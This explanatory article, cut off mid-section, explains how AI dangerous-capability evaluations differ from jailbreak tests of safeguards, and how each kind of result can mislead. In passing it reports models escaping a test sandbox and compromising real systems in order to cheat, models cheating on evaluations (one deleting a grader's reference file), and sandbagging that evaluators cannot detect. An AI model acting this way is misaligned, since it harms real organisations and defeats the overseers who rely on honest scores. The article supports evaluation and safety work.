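# Dangerous-capability evaluations and jailbreak tests of AI models

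## Two different questions about a model

Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes that check them, test for danger in two main ways. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can perform specified tasks that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or solving problems in the production of a pathogen. A jailbreak test is an attempt to defeat the measures that should stop users from getting such help. The results of both are usually given as percentages, so a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

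Suppose a tester builds a simulated company network, cut off from any real one, and asks a model to break in and copy a protected database. The model may refuse, try and fail, or succeed.

In a jailbreak test, the tester starts with a request that the model refuses, asks for the same thing in different ways, and records how often the model helps. Graders differ in how much weight they give to whether that help would get anyone into the network. A capability evaluation measures how often the model reaches the database when it tries. The tester needs to get past any refusals before measuring this, because a model that always refuses could be very good or very bad at intrusion.

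The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a real test like the one in the example, a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", and estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that end with taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These figures don't show whether a member of the public could have gotten either model to carry out the attack.

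### Safeguards and refusal

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help. The most familiar is refusal, which developers train into the model itself. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that scan users' inputs and the model's answers, or monitoring that looks for patterns of misuse across an account. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

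Since a jailbreak test measures a change in behaviour, it needs a starting point. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, builds one into its design. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 hazardous requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. They report the difference as a "resilience gap":

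resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but fell for three of the five larger models. Those three may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the reworked requests or learned to reject anything that looked like a jailbreak, harmful or not. Maple and colleagues therefore want safety scores read alongside capability scores, "because a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". For example, a model may look safe when it is only too weak to follow a disguised request for a network intrusion.

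Sometimes a model's safeguards do not react to a request for harmful information, so no jailbreak is needed. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI then called itself, found such cases when it tested the safeguards of 2023 models with the firm Faculty AI. It also found that basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

### Measuring what a model can do

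Testers who want to measure a model's ability have to keep it from refusing. The most direct way is to use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Testers run it on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with defined environments, rules and scoring. The Last Ones is a single very long task. AISI also uses short "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text.

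A test of a model's abilities can mislead if the model refuses to answer. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet fifty harmful multiple-choice questions in biology. When asked directly, it scored 3.0%, far below random guessing, because it refused more than 90% of the questions, so the score does not show how much biology it knows. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its guide *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists separating refusals from real limits of ability among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate.

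Even when a model doesn't refuse, it will often do much worse than it could if it gets only one attempt, a plain prompt and no tools. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the network example, a model without a scaffold could describe an intrusion but couldn't run any commands.

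Past experience gives some reason for caution about any claim to have found a model's limit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recalls that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. The model already had the ability, but earlier prompts had not brought it out. Similarly, the AI Security Institute let each attempt at The Last Ones run to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, and found that scores were still rising at that limit.

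### Who would do the harm, and what the model does unasked

Breaking into a simulated network is an impressive skill, but how dangerous it is depends on who would use it and what else they have. A threat model describes who might cause what harm, with which resources and by which steps. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly still doesn't supply centrifuges, so its explanation is of little use to a lone amateur, but it might help a state that already has engineers and a civilian nuclear programme.

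The threat model also limits the conclusions a score can support. The simulated network in The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside the network, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The finding is useful for assessing the threat from criminals who target small firms, but it is much weaker evidence about an attack on a bank.

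Propensity, what a model tends to do unprompted, is a separate property from what it can do. CSIS notes that a model with no bad tendencies can still be dangerous by obeying a malicious user, and that a model can also break rules while trying to be helpful. Two incidents in 2026 showed ability and propensity in the same test run. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. AISI then found that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. The testers had not specified what was off limits, partly because the models "were not helpful-only variants", according to the incident report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises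 UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It seems the testers had relied on the models' training to restrain them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's distinction

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024) calls dangerous-capability tests "maximal capability evaluations" and jailbreak tests "safeguard evaluations", and distinguishes them by purpose, timing and tools.

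| | Maximal capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the upper limit of a harmful ability and identify the safeguards it calls for | Judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and guide decisions on release |
| Timing | After the model has learned to follow instructions, before developers add safeguards | After developers add safeguards, and again when the model, its tools or the safeguards change |
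| Tools | Everything available, including further training, prompts and scaffolds | Mainly prompts |

The timing of the test matters most. Shevlane and colleagues had already warned that results from the end of a long development process would probably reveal little about the underlying model, especially after safety training. A tester who runs the network intrusion test only on the finished product, with every safeguard on, cannot separate the model's ability from its tendency to refuse.

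The threat model limits what "everything available" includes. The Frontier Model Forum asks testers to choose a specific adversary rather than imagine one with unlimited resources. This could be a customer who abuses a paid service, or a thief who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power and data to train it much further. A tester simulating the thief may retrain the model only as far as the thief could. The Forum cites a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, as its example of a maximal capability evaluation.

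The taxonomy's description of the tools for safeguard evaluations looks too narrow. In 2023, AISI and Faculty AI tested safeguards with further training as well as prompts, and anyone who has a copy of a model can do the same. The taxonomy describes the scope of these tests better. Some look for general weaknesses, such as a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard, while others check whether the protections in one field hold, such as those meant to keep a model from helping to create a new pathogen.

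The Forum puts studies with human subjects under a separate heading. These studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people with access to a model do at a harmful task than people without access.

In practice, the two kinds of test also use different questions. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading set on hazardous knowledge without refusing. Those questions only border on misuse, so they can measure what a model knows but can't test its safeguards. A well-known set of openly harmful requests had the opposite defect. Most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime parts once the testers applied a simple jailbreak, so the scores are very little help in identifying which models could do real damage.

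A question can serve both purposes only if a safety-trained model refuses it, a weak model gets it wrong and a helpful-only model can answer it. Such questions are scarce. Brown and colleagues kept fifty in biology and some more in cybersecurity from 4,800 machine-written candidates.

### Where the two practices came from

Attacks on safeguards grew out of red-teaming. The term comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams", according to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Cybersecurity firms adopted the term for exercises in which hired hackers try to break into a client's systems. AI companies then began red-teaming language models, at first mostly to catch offensive or embarrassing output. *What is red teaming?*, an October 2023 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, collects several early cases. In one, Google DeepMind used a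 language model to write test questions for its chatbot Gopher and a scoring model to pick out the questions that had drawn harmful replies.

Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat, its first product to integrate GPT-4, addressed both questions, though nobody labelled them that way. More than 20 specialists first probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's own protections to learn what risks the model carried. Once the product was taking shape, more than 50 specialists tested it with the protections on. The second round turned up new risks, including some that there had been no sign of in the first.

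Capability evaluation developed at about the same time, out of concern about far larger harms. ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to "self-proliferate", which includes copying themselves to new machines and acquiring money and computing power. OpenAI and its outside testers also checked whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations and buy certain chemicals. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed a framework for this scattered work. They divided it into evaluations of dangerous capabilities and evaluations of "alignment", meaning a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

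Resistance to malicious users was classed as part of alignment in that scheme. This made sense while the main safeguard was the model's own refusal. It fits badly once developers also rely on filters and account monitoring, which are not part of the model's character. By February 2024, the AI Safety Institute listed safeguards as a separate workstream, alongside misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems.

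### Three meanings of "red-teaming"

The military term "red teaming" is now used for all of this work, which causes a good deal of confusion. CSET calls the term's definition "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity. Many people take an AI red team to be a group that attacks a model's safeguards by trying to make it produce output it should not. The Frontier Model Forum's definition also included the search for harmful capabilities and for threats to infrastructure. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute described red teaming as a single activity in which experts test a model's capabilities and break its safeguards. In November of that year, the AI Security Institute used the term for in-depth assessments in which threat experts work through scenarios with a model, and did not mention breaking safeguards there.

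Anthropic's 2023 work on biological risk shows how closely capability evaluations and jailbreak tests can overlap. The company had leading biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours probing its model. It taught them how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without the monitoring that its public products had. The jailbreaks were only a way to get past the model's refusals so that Anthropic could learn how much expert knowledge the model had.

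Red teaming has also come to mean attacking an evaluation's own conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* uses the label "Red Team" both for a new method, from February 2026, of generating jailbreaks that get past a developer's defences, and for a July 2026 study that found models cheating in every one of the Institute's cyber capability evaluations. The cheating study bears on whether the Institute's own scores mean what readers take them to mean.

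To avoid confusion, three plainer terms replace "red-teaming" below. A jailbreak test is an attack on a model's safeguards, whoever carries it out. Capability evaluation includes expert probing of what a model can do, even when the experts use jailbreaks. An adversarial check is an attempt to show that an evaluation's score is wrong, for instance because the model cheated or the testers drew out too little of its ability. The word "red-teaming" appears only where a source uses it, with a note on which of the three is meant.

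## What each result can prove, and why both tests need adversaries

Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, so AISI knows that the model can do it. If all ten attempts had failed, AISI could have concluded much less, because a different prompt, a better scaffold or another attempt might have worked.

Jailbreak tests have the same asymmetry. One working jailbreak proves that the safeguards have a hole, whereas a week of failed attempts shows only that these testers didn't find one with these methods. Both kinds of test therefore give lower bounds on how capable the model is and how weak its safeguards are. A developer's claim that a model lacks an ability, or that its safeguards hold, is only as reliable as the search for evidence against it.

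A model's true capability can be far above the lower bound that an evaluation establishes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When a project called Naptime put the same model in a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

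Even a success proves an ability only if the model really did the task, and only for tasks of that kind. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the set. Real attacks, however, are not drawn from that set, so the score may not predict how well the model would carry them out.

Finding a weakness in a model's safeguards is no longer very informative, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some kinds of malicious request, however, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as they did the other. A jailbreak test is therefore more useful when it measures how much effort or money an attack takes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many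 dollars an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon the first jailbreak comes within a fixed budget of strategies and conversation turns. A successful attack by a tester sets an upper limit on the effort required. If a tester broke the safeguards in ten hours, an equally skilled attacker needs ten hours at most, and a more skilled one might need far less.

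### What thirty failures show

Failures do carry some information, and simple statistics show how much. Suppose a model fails a task in 30 independent attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. For an upper bound with 95% confidence, testers look for the p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

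A model that never succeeded in 30 attempts could therefore still succeed almost one time in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper bound, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 attempts without a success. That is easy with short questions but very expensive with a task as long as The Last Ones. Ten attempts at that task without a success would have left a bound of about 26%, so failures often prove least in the tests that look most like real attacks.

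The bound also holds only for the elicitation that the testers used. A thousand more runs of GPT-4 Turbo in its original scaffold would have given a very precise estimate near 5% without revealing the 71%.

It is also easy to run attempts that are not independent. If testers spread 30 attempts over three tasks, and the model fails each task for one persistent reason, they have something closer to three observations than thirty. The reason may be a fault in the test rather than a limit of the model. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. Repeating such a task makes a wrong conclusion about the model look better supported.

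For safeguards, the same sum is less reassuring still. If 30 testers of equal skill all fail to find a jailbreak, up to 9.5% of similar attackers might find one. Among 1,000 attackers that would be 95 people, and it takes only one to publish the method. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, therefore want developers to keep testing after release, when far more people are looking for holes. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.)

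### When the model may be failing on purpose

Better prompts and scaffolds help when a model fails because the testers asked badly. They may not help if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why sandbagging would be so hard for testers to catch.

Mahran describes every agent, whether a model or its evaluator, by the inputs that it cannot tell apart. Write s ~A t when evaluator A can't distinguish inputs s and t, and s ~B t when model B can't. The model is at least as sharp as the evaluator if, for every pair of inputs,

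s ~B t implies s ~A t

A model that can distinguish everything the evaluator can is always able to ignore some of what it perceives and answer as a less perceptive model would. A less perceptive model can't imitate a more perceptive one in the same way. Suppose two pieces of code differ only in a subtle security flaw. A model that can't see the flaw has to give the same answer for both, and an evaluator who can see it will notice the mistake. A model that does see the flaw can still choose to give the same answer for both, and the evaluator can't tell whether it missed the flaw or is pretending.

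No test of behaviour can therefore expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. This result shows that such deception is possible, but doesn't show how often it happens. Mahran assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things and can work out the right imitation, and real models may imitate badly. He also treats a further trained model as a new agent, so his result leaves open whether training could bring out the hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods on models that researchers trained to hide abilities behind a password.

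This problem has already come up in a safety argument from Google DeepMind, which used five tests to argue that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers objected that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and motive to do badly on such tests. The argument therefore assumed the inability it was supposed to prove. They also thought only two of the five tests meaningfully supported the conclusion. They would accept the weaker claim that failing the tests is evidence that the model lacks some of the skills needed for covert scheming.

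The objection is sound, but sandbagging well is difficult. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists evidence that would make sandbagging unlikely. A developer can check whether the model thinks of the strategy at all, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones. Hiding only one ability leaves a conspicuous gap in a model's results, and underperforming everywhere gives developers a reason to train the weakness away. Redwood thought the models of the time were only borderline capable of this kind of reasoning. Developers would have to reassess that for every new model.

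### Combining the two results

Someone who wants to misuse a deployed model has to get past the safeguards and then get the task done. The chance of harm through the deployed system is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(safeguards bypassed) × P(task done, given the bypass)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of would-be attackers get past a model's safeguards, and 40% of those then complete a network intrusion with its help. A would-be attacker picked at random then has a 20% × 40% = 8% chance of success. Suppose also that a helpful-only version of the model completes the intrusion in 60% of tests. A thief who has stolen the model and removed its safeguards might also succeed 60% of the time. A developer who ran only one of the tests would have either the 20% from the jailbreak test or the 60% from the capability evaluation, and neither is the risk from the released product.

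Multiplying 20% by 60% to get 12% is no substitute for a measurement, because the chance of finishing the task after a bypass may differ from the helpful-only score. Models may do worse work under a jailbreak than when they answer freely, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. The bypass may also be partial, so that the model helps with some steps and refuses others. Professional testers also build scaffolds that an ordinary attacker couldn't. But people who defeat the safeguards are probably more skilled than those who don't, which raises their chance of finishing the task.

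For a similar reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, has separate measures for a model's knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of its answers. The harm measure covers only the requests the model answered, so a model that refuses almost everything can still score high if its few answers are dangerous.

Jailbreak testers can measure part of the loss in answer quality by grading answers against those of the unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from the version without safeguards. However, they define a universal jailbreak as one that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. A jailbreak that makes the answers slightly worse therefore doesn't count as universal, though it might still be good enough for an attacker.

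The 20% also needs a unit. In the example it's a share of attackers, but many jailbreak studies report a share of requests. If an intrusion needs help with ten requests, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. With a universal jailbreak that works on all ten, the chance stays near 20%. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, nearly everyone who reads about it gets through until the developer fixes the flaw. The risk in the example then rises from 8% to 40% without any change in the model.

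Clymer and colleagues replace the single bypass rate with time. Their testers record E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards. If a person with an unprotected model would make Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards the same person arrives at the same point later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards, given the time spent. For example, an attacker who makes ten requests a day needs 20 days to make 200. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 60 is the same as it would have been on day 20 with an unprotected model. Whether the delay prevents harm depends on how long people persist. The developer therefore averages the chance of success over the time that novices are likely to spend, multiplies it by the expected number of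 attempts and the damage from each success, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI.

The two-factor formula leaves out that subtraction. An attacker with an 8% chance of success using the model might have had a 5% chance without it. Clymer and colleagues include the subtraction, but they assume that safeguards only slow the attacker down, so their model leaves out any jailbreak tax that the grading doesn't pick up. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The two-factor formula is enough to show why a developer needs both tests, but their model is better for deciding whether a particular delay is long enough.

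### Attacking the task suite

Jailbreak tests have adversaries by definition. In a capability evaluation, testers can write the tasks, run the model and count the passes without assigning anyone to check whether a model could pass while lacking the ability being tested.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, gave that job to a program called BenchJack. It directs a coding model to study how a task suite runs and grades its tasks, search for known types of flaw, and build an exploit that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit must follow the suite's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test. If it succeeds, an ordinary test run could produce a false score in the same way.

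BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten suites that Wang and colleagues tried, which covered software engineering, web browsing, and desktop and terminal use. On nine of them, it got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues counted 219 distinct flaws, in categories such as poor separation between the model and the grader, answers the model could access, and graders that relied on output the model could influence. They then had BenchJack repair flaws and attack again in rounds. On four suites without fatal design flaws, the share of exploitable tasks fell from almost 100% to under 10%, and on two of these, BenchJack could find no more exploits within three rounds.

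These weren't tests of dangerous capabilities, and an exploit proves only that a score could be wrong. Testers still have to read the records of real runs to learn whether a model took the shortcut. Those records are worth reading because *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the passes when 22 models attempted hacking challenges without being told not to cheat. Wang and colleagues favour repairing test suites in advance because cheating detectors are unreliable and each later check costs money.

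It seems best both to instruct models to attack a test while it is being built and to audit its ordinary runs later. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a suite of long engineering tasks, used both methods. In the audit, language models read every run and people checked each finding by hand. An exploit attempt counted only if the model's commands showed it, even if the model later reversed it or the system blocked it. Stated reasoning could support a finding but couldn't establish it, since models differ greatly in how much reasoning they reveal.

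An audit for cheating, like the tests themselves, sets only a lower bound, so finding no cheating doesn't prove there was none. AISI's automated monitor may miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating it detects as a minimum. For its published capability results, people also review the records, and AISI claims only that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully.

A jailbreak team attacks a product's safeguards, which is a different job from attacking a task suite. Clymer and colleagues have their jailbreak team stand in for a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They hire people more skilled than such a novice, pay them well for success and make sure they hold no shares in the developer. A team member succeeds by getting useful answers to harmful requests without triggering the measures that would get an account banned.

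A checking team tries to show that an evaluation's conclusion is wrong. Part of the time, it takes the model's role and looks for ways to pass a task without doing the intended work. Scores can be too low as well as too high, so the team should also try harder than the original testers did to get the model to complete tasks they recorded as failures. Getting the model to complete one of these tasks is as much a success for the team as finding a cheat.

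After a successful jailbreak, the developer fixes the safeguards, which makes the product harder to misuse. When a check finds a flaw in a capability evaluation, the testers fix the tasks, grading or elicitation and run it again, which improves the estimate of how dangerous the model is but doesn't make the model any safer. They also need to rerun the evaluation on models they tested earlier, or comparisons between models will partly reflect changes to the suite.

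### Ways a score can be wrong

| Effect | Error | What happens | How a checker can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | Weak elicitation | The testers use poor prompts, few tools or too few attempts | Try a stronger scaffold, more attempts or further training |
| Score too low | Leftover refusals | The model declines part of the task | Read the failures and rerun them on a helpful-only model |
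| Score too low | Sandbagging | The model holds back on purpose | Look for odd gaps in ability and train on similar tasks |
| Score too low | Broken tasks | A fault makes the task impossible | Have a person or a scripted solution complete it |
| Score too high | Cheating | The model reaches the goal by a forbidden route | Attack the suite beforehand and audit the passes |
| Score too high | Leaked answers | The model saw the solution in training or can find it during the test | Write new tasks or change old ones substantially |
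| Score too high | Lax grading | The grader accepts wrong or empty work | Submit bad answers on purpose |
| Valid score, wrong conclusion | Unrepresentative tasks | The tasks omit what makes the real attack hard or easy | Ask specialists to compare each task with the threat model |

Errors in opposite directions can hide each other in a single score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a suite of 100 tasks, but it cheated on 10 of the tasks it passed and refused 20 of the tasks it failed. It has shown that it can do 30 tasks without cheating, and it might be able to do 50 or more.

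*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) collects real cases from security testing. In one, a model that had to extract hidden text from a file wrote out a command and its correct result without running the command. It had evidently seen the challenge in training. In another, a model got a nearly perfect score on a debugging task by deleting the file that the grader compared its answer to.

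Even an honest score may measure the wrong thing. Several evaluations took tasks from a well-known student hacking competition, but Gekker and colleagues note that some of its puzzles test general computer science and have little to do with security. Pass/fail scoring is also a problem because a model that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the last step scores zero. That is reasonable if the concern is a model acting alone. But a skilled person could use the model for the parts he finds hard. To assess that risk, testers should score each step separately, since the completed steps matter more than the final result.

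Fixing one error in a test can introduce another. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a model asked to find a security flaw in some code. If it has internet access, it may look the flaw up instead of discovering it. If testers cut the connection, the test becomes less realistic, because real attackers are online. Stronger elicitation creates a similar conflict, because more tools and attempts bring out more ability but also give the model more chances to cheat. A tester who improves the scaffold should therefore audit the passes again.

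### Declaring the assumptions

A percentage alone doesn't show which of these errors the testers have ruled out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For existing models, they name three assumptions a developer needs before treating a failed test as a sign of safety.

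One assumption is that the testers have considered every relevant way of causing harm. A model that can't break into a network might still write messages that trick an employee into giving an attacker access. Another is that the test task is a necessary step, so a model that fails it can't do the real thing either. This doesn't hold if the real target has an easier way in that the simulation lacks. The developer also has to assume that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability.

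Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could perhaps justify all of these for misuse by people. The testers would need to understand the threat as well as the attackers do, and to have advantages over them, such as a helpful-only model and the ability to train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. They see no way at present to justify all of these for a model acting on its own, since it might find routes to harm that no human has thought of.

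Forecasts about future models require further assumptions. A developer who plans to stop at the first warning sign assumes that the sign must appear before the dangerous ability, that the gap between them is large enough, and that testers will run the right test within that gap. Barnett and Thiergart see no rigorous support for these assumptions. The warning sign and the dangerous ability could arise together from a common cause, and there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous one for forecasters to build a track record.

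Their proposed rule would stop development if evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the developer failed to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, those assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Given their beliefs about autonomous systems, the rule would stop a good deal of work immediately. Regulators who find that too strict could still require the declaration, which would take little effort and let outsiders see where an argument is weak.

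All three assumptions are about not missing a danger. Barnett and Thiergart don't claim that their list is complete, and the work on cheating suggests adding a fourth assumption, that models passed by using the ability the test was supposed to measure. A developer who reports a rise in hacking skill, or an institute that ranks models by it, also depends on that assumption.

### Whether the search for better elicitation can end

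Adequate elicitation is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, because someone can always suggest another prompt, another tool or another round of training. If a claim that a model lacks a capability is only as good as the search for that capability, and nobody can finish the search, it may seem that no evaluation could support a decision to release a model.

Redwood proposes setting an upper bound on the attacker's ability instead of the model's. The developer tests the model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the attackers it worries about. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists are unlikely to get it. The developer adds a safety margin for imperfect elicitation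 and repeats the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly says that attackers differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, which gives an idea of how large a margin might have to be.

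Safeguard results can likewise be tied to a stated budget. *AI Security Leaderboard* models an attacker who tries a pool of possible jailbreaks one at a time, paying for each query. It gives one cost estimate for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before testing them fully, and another for one who fully tests every candidate. It does not count minor variations of one technique as separate discoveries. With such an estimate, a developer can say that its safeguards should hold against an attacker who spends less than a certain amount, and others can test that claim.

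None of this is a guarantee. In the forum thread *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant thinks developers can't prove that a model will never do something, whatever elicitation techniques are invented later, but can forecast a range for its ability. They would then treat the model differently once the top of that range crossed an agreed limit. Engineers handle most hazards this way, and it's a reasonable standard here as long as the range allows for new methods as well as chance, which the confidence bound from 30 failed attempts doesn't do because it allows only for chance.

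The jump from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2 is a problem for this reply, since few developers would have chosen a margin wide enough to cover it. Specifying the attacker helps somewhat. A novice might not have been able to build Naptime's scaffold, so the low score could have been a fair guide to what novices could do at the time. But that would have stopped being true once anyone could copy the method. A bound that applies only to a specified attacker therefore needs an expiry date, and the developer has to be able to act when that date arrives.

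Developers who keep a model on their own servers can do that. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if safeguards suddenly fail after release. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level because the attacker needs a long time to cause the harm. A developer who promises to respond within one month would be in time. The numbers are only illustrative, and they admit that the approach doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days to cause.

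A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. To test such a model, the developer would need testers who could stand in for everyone who might improve it later, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to match the whole machine-learning research community. Shevlane and colleagues add that a model may later use other models as tools, including ones that didn't exist at the time of testing. States are hard to stand in for even when the weights stay private, because they may have specialists as good as the evaluators and the extent of their abilities is secret. If a state steals the weights, the evaluators also lose most of their advantage.

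Attacker budgets don't help in assessing a model that might act on its own, because there is no novice attacker whose resources testers can exceed. The relevant limit is what the model can do, including things no tester has thought to ask for. A developer can still argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in this way, but the argument needs evidence that the model isn't sandbagging and a wide gap between its best results and the abilities that would cause concern.

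## How dangerous tasks are set, run and scored

Testers should work out how someone might cause a harm before they write tasks to test for it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) sets out the steps in order: testers map the pathways to a harm, identify the abilities that attackers lack, write tasks that stand in for those abilities, and decide in advance which results would count as dangerous. AISI thinks nobody can turn a score into an assessment of risk without first mapping those pathways.

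### From an attack to a set of tasks

A criminal who wants a company's customer database has to get into the network, find the machine that holds the data, gain the rights to read it and copy it out. Free tools make some of this easy, but other parts take years of practice and stop most people. The tasks should concentrate on these hard parts, because a model that only speeds up the easy ones doesn't change who can carry out the attack.

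Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they write proxy tasks, which need similar skills but do no damage. AISI wants specialists to check that each proxy tracks the dangerous ability. Together, the tasks also have to cover the whole pathway to harm. AISI found that a model's results can differ greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a model that does badly at cryptography may still be good at attacking websites.

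The wording of the prompts depends on the threat model. For tests of what an inexperienced attacker could do, AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. An expert's prompts might draw out help that a novice would never get.

### AISI's narrow cyber tasks

By July 2026, AISI had 96 short capture-the-flag tasks. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the tasks, so that new models can be compared with old ones:

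| Level | Experience needed | People at this level | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | Data analysts | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | Ransomware developers, security analysts | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | Veterans who know several areas of attack and defence | 8 |

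The difficulty levels indicate which attackers a model could help. A model that reliably solves practitioner tasks gives an opportunistic criminal skills he lacks, but mostly saves a veteran time. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

With so few expert tasks, the choice of tasks matters a good deal. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI first works out a model's success rate on each task and then treats each task as one observation:

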